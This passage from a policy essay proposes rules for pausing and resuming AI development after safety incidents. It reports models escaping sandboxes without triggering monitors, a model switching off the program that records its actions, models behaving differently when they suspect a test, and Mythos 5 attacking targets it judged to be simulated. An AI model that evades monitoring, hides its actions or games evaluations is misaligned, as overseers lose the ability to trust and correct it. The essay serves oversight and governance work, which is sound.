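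*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) also gives some reason for calm, citing a finding by Knecht and colleagues that the test awareness models voice has little effect on their behaviour. But the effect on a particular model is often unknown. Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced test awareness so often that the results were unreliable.

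Better tests can reduce the problem. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios to resemble real research inside an AI company, and the models did little better than chance at telling them from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how easily models recognize a given test, so a reviewer could check it before relying on it.

Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, suspicion halves the share of cases that the test flags, from 80 to 40 percent of real hazards and from 10 to 5 percent of harmless ones. A flag would still raise the chance of danger from 5 to about 30 percent, but a clean result would lower it only to about 3 percent, instead of about 1 percent. The test would also miss three in five real hazards, instead of one in five.

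A developer should generally trust an alarming result more than a reassuring one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the July incident in simulation to test whether the model behaved badly only because it thought the people involved weren't real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

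### When the tests cannot tell

Suppose a test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often. Reviewers who first estimate a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous will have the same estimate two weeks later, when the deadline forces a decision. Without new evidence, the outcome depends on the default at expiry or the burden of proof, so whoever drafted the rule has already chosen it.

One answer is to resume work unless someone shows danger. This keeps a suspicion nobody can confirm from ending a project, and it gives worried staff a reason to build a better test. The company can also monitor the model after the restart, although monitors are becoming less dependable. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's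 attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude the many runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties monitors depend on were weakening faster than they had expected.

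The opposite answer is to stay paused unless someone shows that it is safe to resume. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the model and the data but may have no way to meet that burden. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where fixed tests, monitoring, and audits in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour each fall short. A team that had to prove safety with these tools might never restart, or it might lower the standard until the model passed. Experts also disagree on how to read the results. Some of the 25 interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* doubted that honeypots provide meaningful evidence.

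Whether the company should resume depends on how bad the harm could be. With the figures in the worked example, it should resume, because 5 percent is well below the 25 percent needed to justify the 90-day extension. If the extension could avert ten times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent, and the company should stay paused.

Reviewers can often check whether engineers have fixed a particular fault and whether the safeguards would hold even if the model misbehaved, instead of trying to answer the harder question of whether the model is safe. They can test both within a few weeks, although AISI's interviewees also disagreed about whether such safeguards are enough to prevent harm.

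### An illustrative rule

The rule below is invented, and a company would have to adjust its numbers. It is meant to cover both catastrophic hazards and those too small for a government order. A model that broke out of its test environment without hurting anyone would probably count as a reportable incident under the interpretation of the FRONTIER Act in *Congress moves at tech pace*, but the Secretary could stop the work only if the danger were much larger.

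| | Initial stop | Investigation | Extended stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest duration | 3 days | 14 more days | 30 more days |
| Evidence needed | One credible report: a recorded event, or a named person's account of specific facts | A written finding that a dangerous explanation remains plausible | A written finding that the hazard is at least 25 percent likely to be real (5 percent if it could kill people), or that a safeguard has failed and nobody has repaired it |
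| Who decides | The safety lead on duty | A safety reviewer who does not report to the project's managers | Three people independent of the project, at least one from outside the company |
| If nobody decides in time | Work resumes | The suspect activity stays stopped and other work resumes | The suspect activity stays stopped and other work resumes |
| Renewal | Only for a new event or a new test result | One extra week if the test is late, with written reasons | A new finding each time, based on a new test result or a failed repair; two renewals at most |

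The safety lead stops the work and saves the logs. The reviewer chooses the test and records, before it starts, which result would justify an extended stop. The project's chief engineer makes the repair. If the reviewer hasn't started the test within a week, the independent panel gives the job to another team. If the project's managers withhold logs or computers, the delay doesn't count toward the time limit.

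The reviewer also writes the release conditions on the day the investigation begins. In most cases, engineers must close every known route to the event, and someone who didn't build the repair must try to defeat it and fail. The stop ends on the day the project meets these conditions, even if the time limit hasn't expired.

After both renewals, a stop has lasted more than three months, and the board's safety committee must order a redesign, cancel the work, or accept the risk in writing. The committee also takes over within a week if a deadline passes without a decision, so that a suspect activity can't stay stopped simply because everyone forgot about it.

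Because the threshold is lower for lethal hazards, a stop over one can continue even if testing reveals almost nothing. If the starting probability is 5 percent and the test is uninformative, the probability stays at 5 percent, which meets the threshold for a lethal hazard but is far below the threshold for a lesser one. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but reviewers who write them down at least have to say how worried they are.

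### One ambiguous result

Suppose a company tests a model halfway through training. In 6 of 200 runs, the model switches off the program that records its actions. In 4 of those 6, it writes in its reasoning that the situation is a test. Some engineers think the model is treating the scenario as a game. A safety researcher worries that it has learned to earn rewards by hiding what it does.

On day 0, the safety lead stops all training in which any of the company's models can use tools. Text-only training continues. By day 3, the engineers have confirmed from network records that the recording program stopped. Other models that use the same program show no sign of the problem, so their training with tools resumes.

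The reviewer finds the dangerous explanation still plausible, and the investigation begins. The test will be 200 new runs based on the company's real tasks. The reviewer writes down that two or more repeats without any mention of a test would justify an extended stop.

The results arrive on day 14. The model left the recording program alone in all 200 runs, but in 150 of them it wrote that it might be in a test.

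If suspecting a test doesn't change the model's behavior, the 200 clean runs are strong evidence that it behaves differently in realistic work. A model that still switched off the program in 3 percent of runs would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of producing 200 clean runs. But if the model never switches off the program when it suspects a test, only the 50 runs in which it didn't mention suspicion count, and a model with the same 3 percent rate would have about a 22 percent chance of producing 50 clean runs. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 50 without mentioning it.

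The panel meets on day 17 and puts the chance of a real hazard at about 10 percent. It decides that the model could not kill anyone from inside this training environment, so the 25 percent threshold applies and the evidence does not meet it. The model gets most of its tools back. But the recording program is a failed safeguard that nobody has repaired yet, so the panel extends the stop for tasks in which the model could reach it.

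An engineer moves the program to a separate machine, and a colleague tries for four days to interfere with it from inside the training environment but cannot. The last tasks restart on day 24.

The company still doesn't know why the model switched off the program, but it can restart because the repair works whichever explanation is right. The repair blocks only one way for the model to hide its actions. If the model later finds another, the safety lead can order a new stop, and the panel should take the second incident much more seriously than the first.

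### Partial stops and the cost of falling behind

A developer may worry that rules like these would let its rivals overtake it. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden, while its rivals share the benefit.

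One two-week stop would use up little of a company's lead, but repeated stops add up. Suppose a company has 12 initial stops a year, of which four lead to a full investigation and one to a 30-day extension. Work would then be stopped for 122 days, a third of the year. If every stop covered all the company's work, few managers would tolerate the rule for long. If the stops covered a tenth of the work on average, the company would lose the equivalent of about 12 days of full work.

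The scope of a stop therefore matters at least as much as its length. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could define an order by whether particular safeguards are in place. For example, an order could forbid training runs that lack a working network filter without affecting runs that have one.

A partial stop requires knowing where the problem is, which may still be unknown on day 0, as with the gap in OpenAI's network filter in September. In the illustrative rule, the stop is wide for the first three days and narrows as the facts come in, so the most disruptive part is short.

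Narrowing a stop creates a risk that a team can move suspect work to a part of the company the stop doesn't cover. The order should name the activity as well as the project, and the reviewer should check computer use elsewhere in the company.

### Stopping together

A developer could pause without falling as far behind if its competitors paused too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If a model failed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research and notify other developers, who would pause related work. The developers would study the capability, add precautions and resume once they met safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions. In the loosest, developers would pause voluntarily under public pressure, and in the strictest, the law would require them to pause. In the other two, they would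 sign an agreement or share an auditor. Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement among competitors might violate antitrust law.

This early proposal has no second tier. A failed evaluation starts the pause, and the developers have to reach a safety threshold to end it. The proposal also makes a false alarm much more expensive. If five companies of similar size stop because of one odd result, it costs about five times as much as when one stops, but it prevents five times the harm only if all five have the same fault. A request for rivals to stop should therefore usually need more evidence than an internal stop.

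Under the illustrative rule, a company could tell its rivals on day 3 what had happened, so they could check their own models. It would ask them to stop only if the independent panel found that the hazard was real and probably not limited to one company. A flaw in software they all use could justify making that request on the first day.
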